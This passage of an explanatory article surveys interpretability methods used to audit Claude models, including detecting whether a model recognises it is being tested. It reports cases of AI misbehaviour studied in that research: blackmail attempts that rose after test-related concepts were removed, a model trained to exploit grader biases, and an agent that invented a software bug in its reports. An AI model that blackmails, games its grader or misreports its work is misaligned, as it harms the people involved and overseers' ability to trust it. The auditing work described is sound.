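An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one transcript, a distressed user mentioned drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. Natural language autoencoders' descriptions of the model's activations had referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" still produced a Russian reply. The team suspected faulty training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but were still paired with replies in the original language.

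The lens missed this when Gurnee and colleagues had an AI investigator use different tools to assess 18 claims about six transcripts. No Russian words appeared in the lens before "vodka". On four of the six transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the lens as with written descriptions. But the descriptions had an advantage, because the correct answers had come from them. In the Russian case, at least, the champagne test and the training data independently support the descriptions.

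Much less evidence is available for comparing the methods on images. Human raters found neurons in LLaVA-NeXT that matched across pictures and text almost as well as features did. The lens can pick out a face in a drawing made of punctuation marks, but the model processes such a drawing as text. The lens does not seem to have been tested on photographs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no such test for written descriptions. The evidence that Claude represents a photograph of a bridge and the bridge's name in a similar way therefore still comes from dictionaries.

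The methods agree best on an abstract idea, the model's recognition that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this idea in written descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations. Gurnee and colleagues scored the same activations by how strongly the lens showed "fictional" and "simulation" compared with a hundred unrelated words. When an activation flagged by the descriptions was compared with an unflagged one, the flagged one had the higher lens score about 85% of the time. The two methods work in largely different ways, so their agreement is a good sign that the concept comes from the model and not from the methods.

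Removing lens directions can also change a model's behaviour. In a scenario that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to commit blackmail, the model never did so in 180 attempts. Removing a set of lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" raised that number to 13 and cut the share of attempts in which its output described the situation as a test from 71% to 3%. The model still refused in most cases, usually on ethical grounds.

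A harder case involved a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that graded it, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Dictionary features revealed individual habits, including adding chocolate, but not their connection to the supposed biases. Written descriptions revealed that connection, and AI investigators who used them could find the cause without access to the training data. Neither tool's training text mentioned these biases, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model and so already contained some information about them. It may have supplied part of the explanation itself, which would still be useful to an investigator but is weaker evidence about what one activation contains.

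### Putting the methods to practical use

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already moved away from basic research on autoencoders after they gave disappointing results as detectors. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, described a wider change. The team would start from problems that matter for making advanced AI go well, choose those it was best placed to work on, and judge methods by whether they helped. Based on the results so far, it considered this approach more promising. The paper's opening example is Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from recognising tests, which aimed to learn how the model would behave rather than to catalogue its concepts.

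Anthropic's researchers have also used the newer methods in practice. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used written descriptions in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and they plan to use them in future audits to check whether a model recognises a test without saying so. To try to change what a model represents, Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to. They then tested it without interruptions, on reports about work in which an agent had invented a software bug, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the lens directions for 176 words about ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so the training seems to have worked largely through those concepts.
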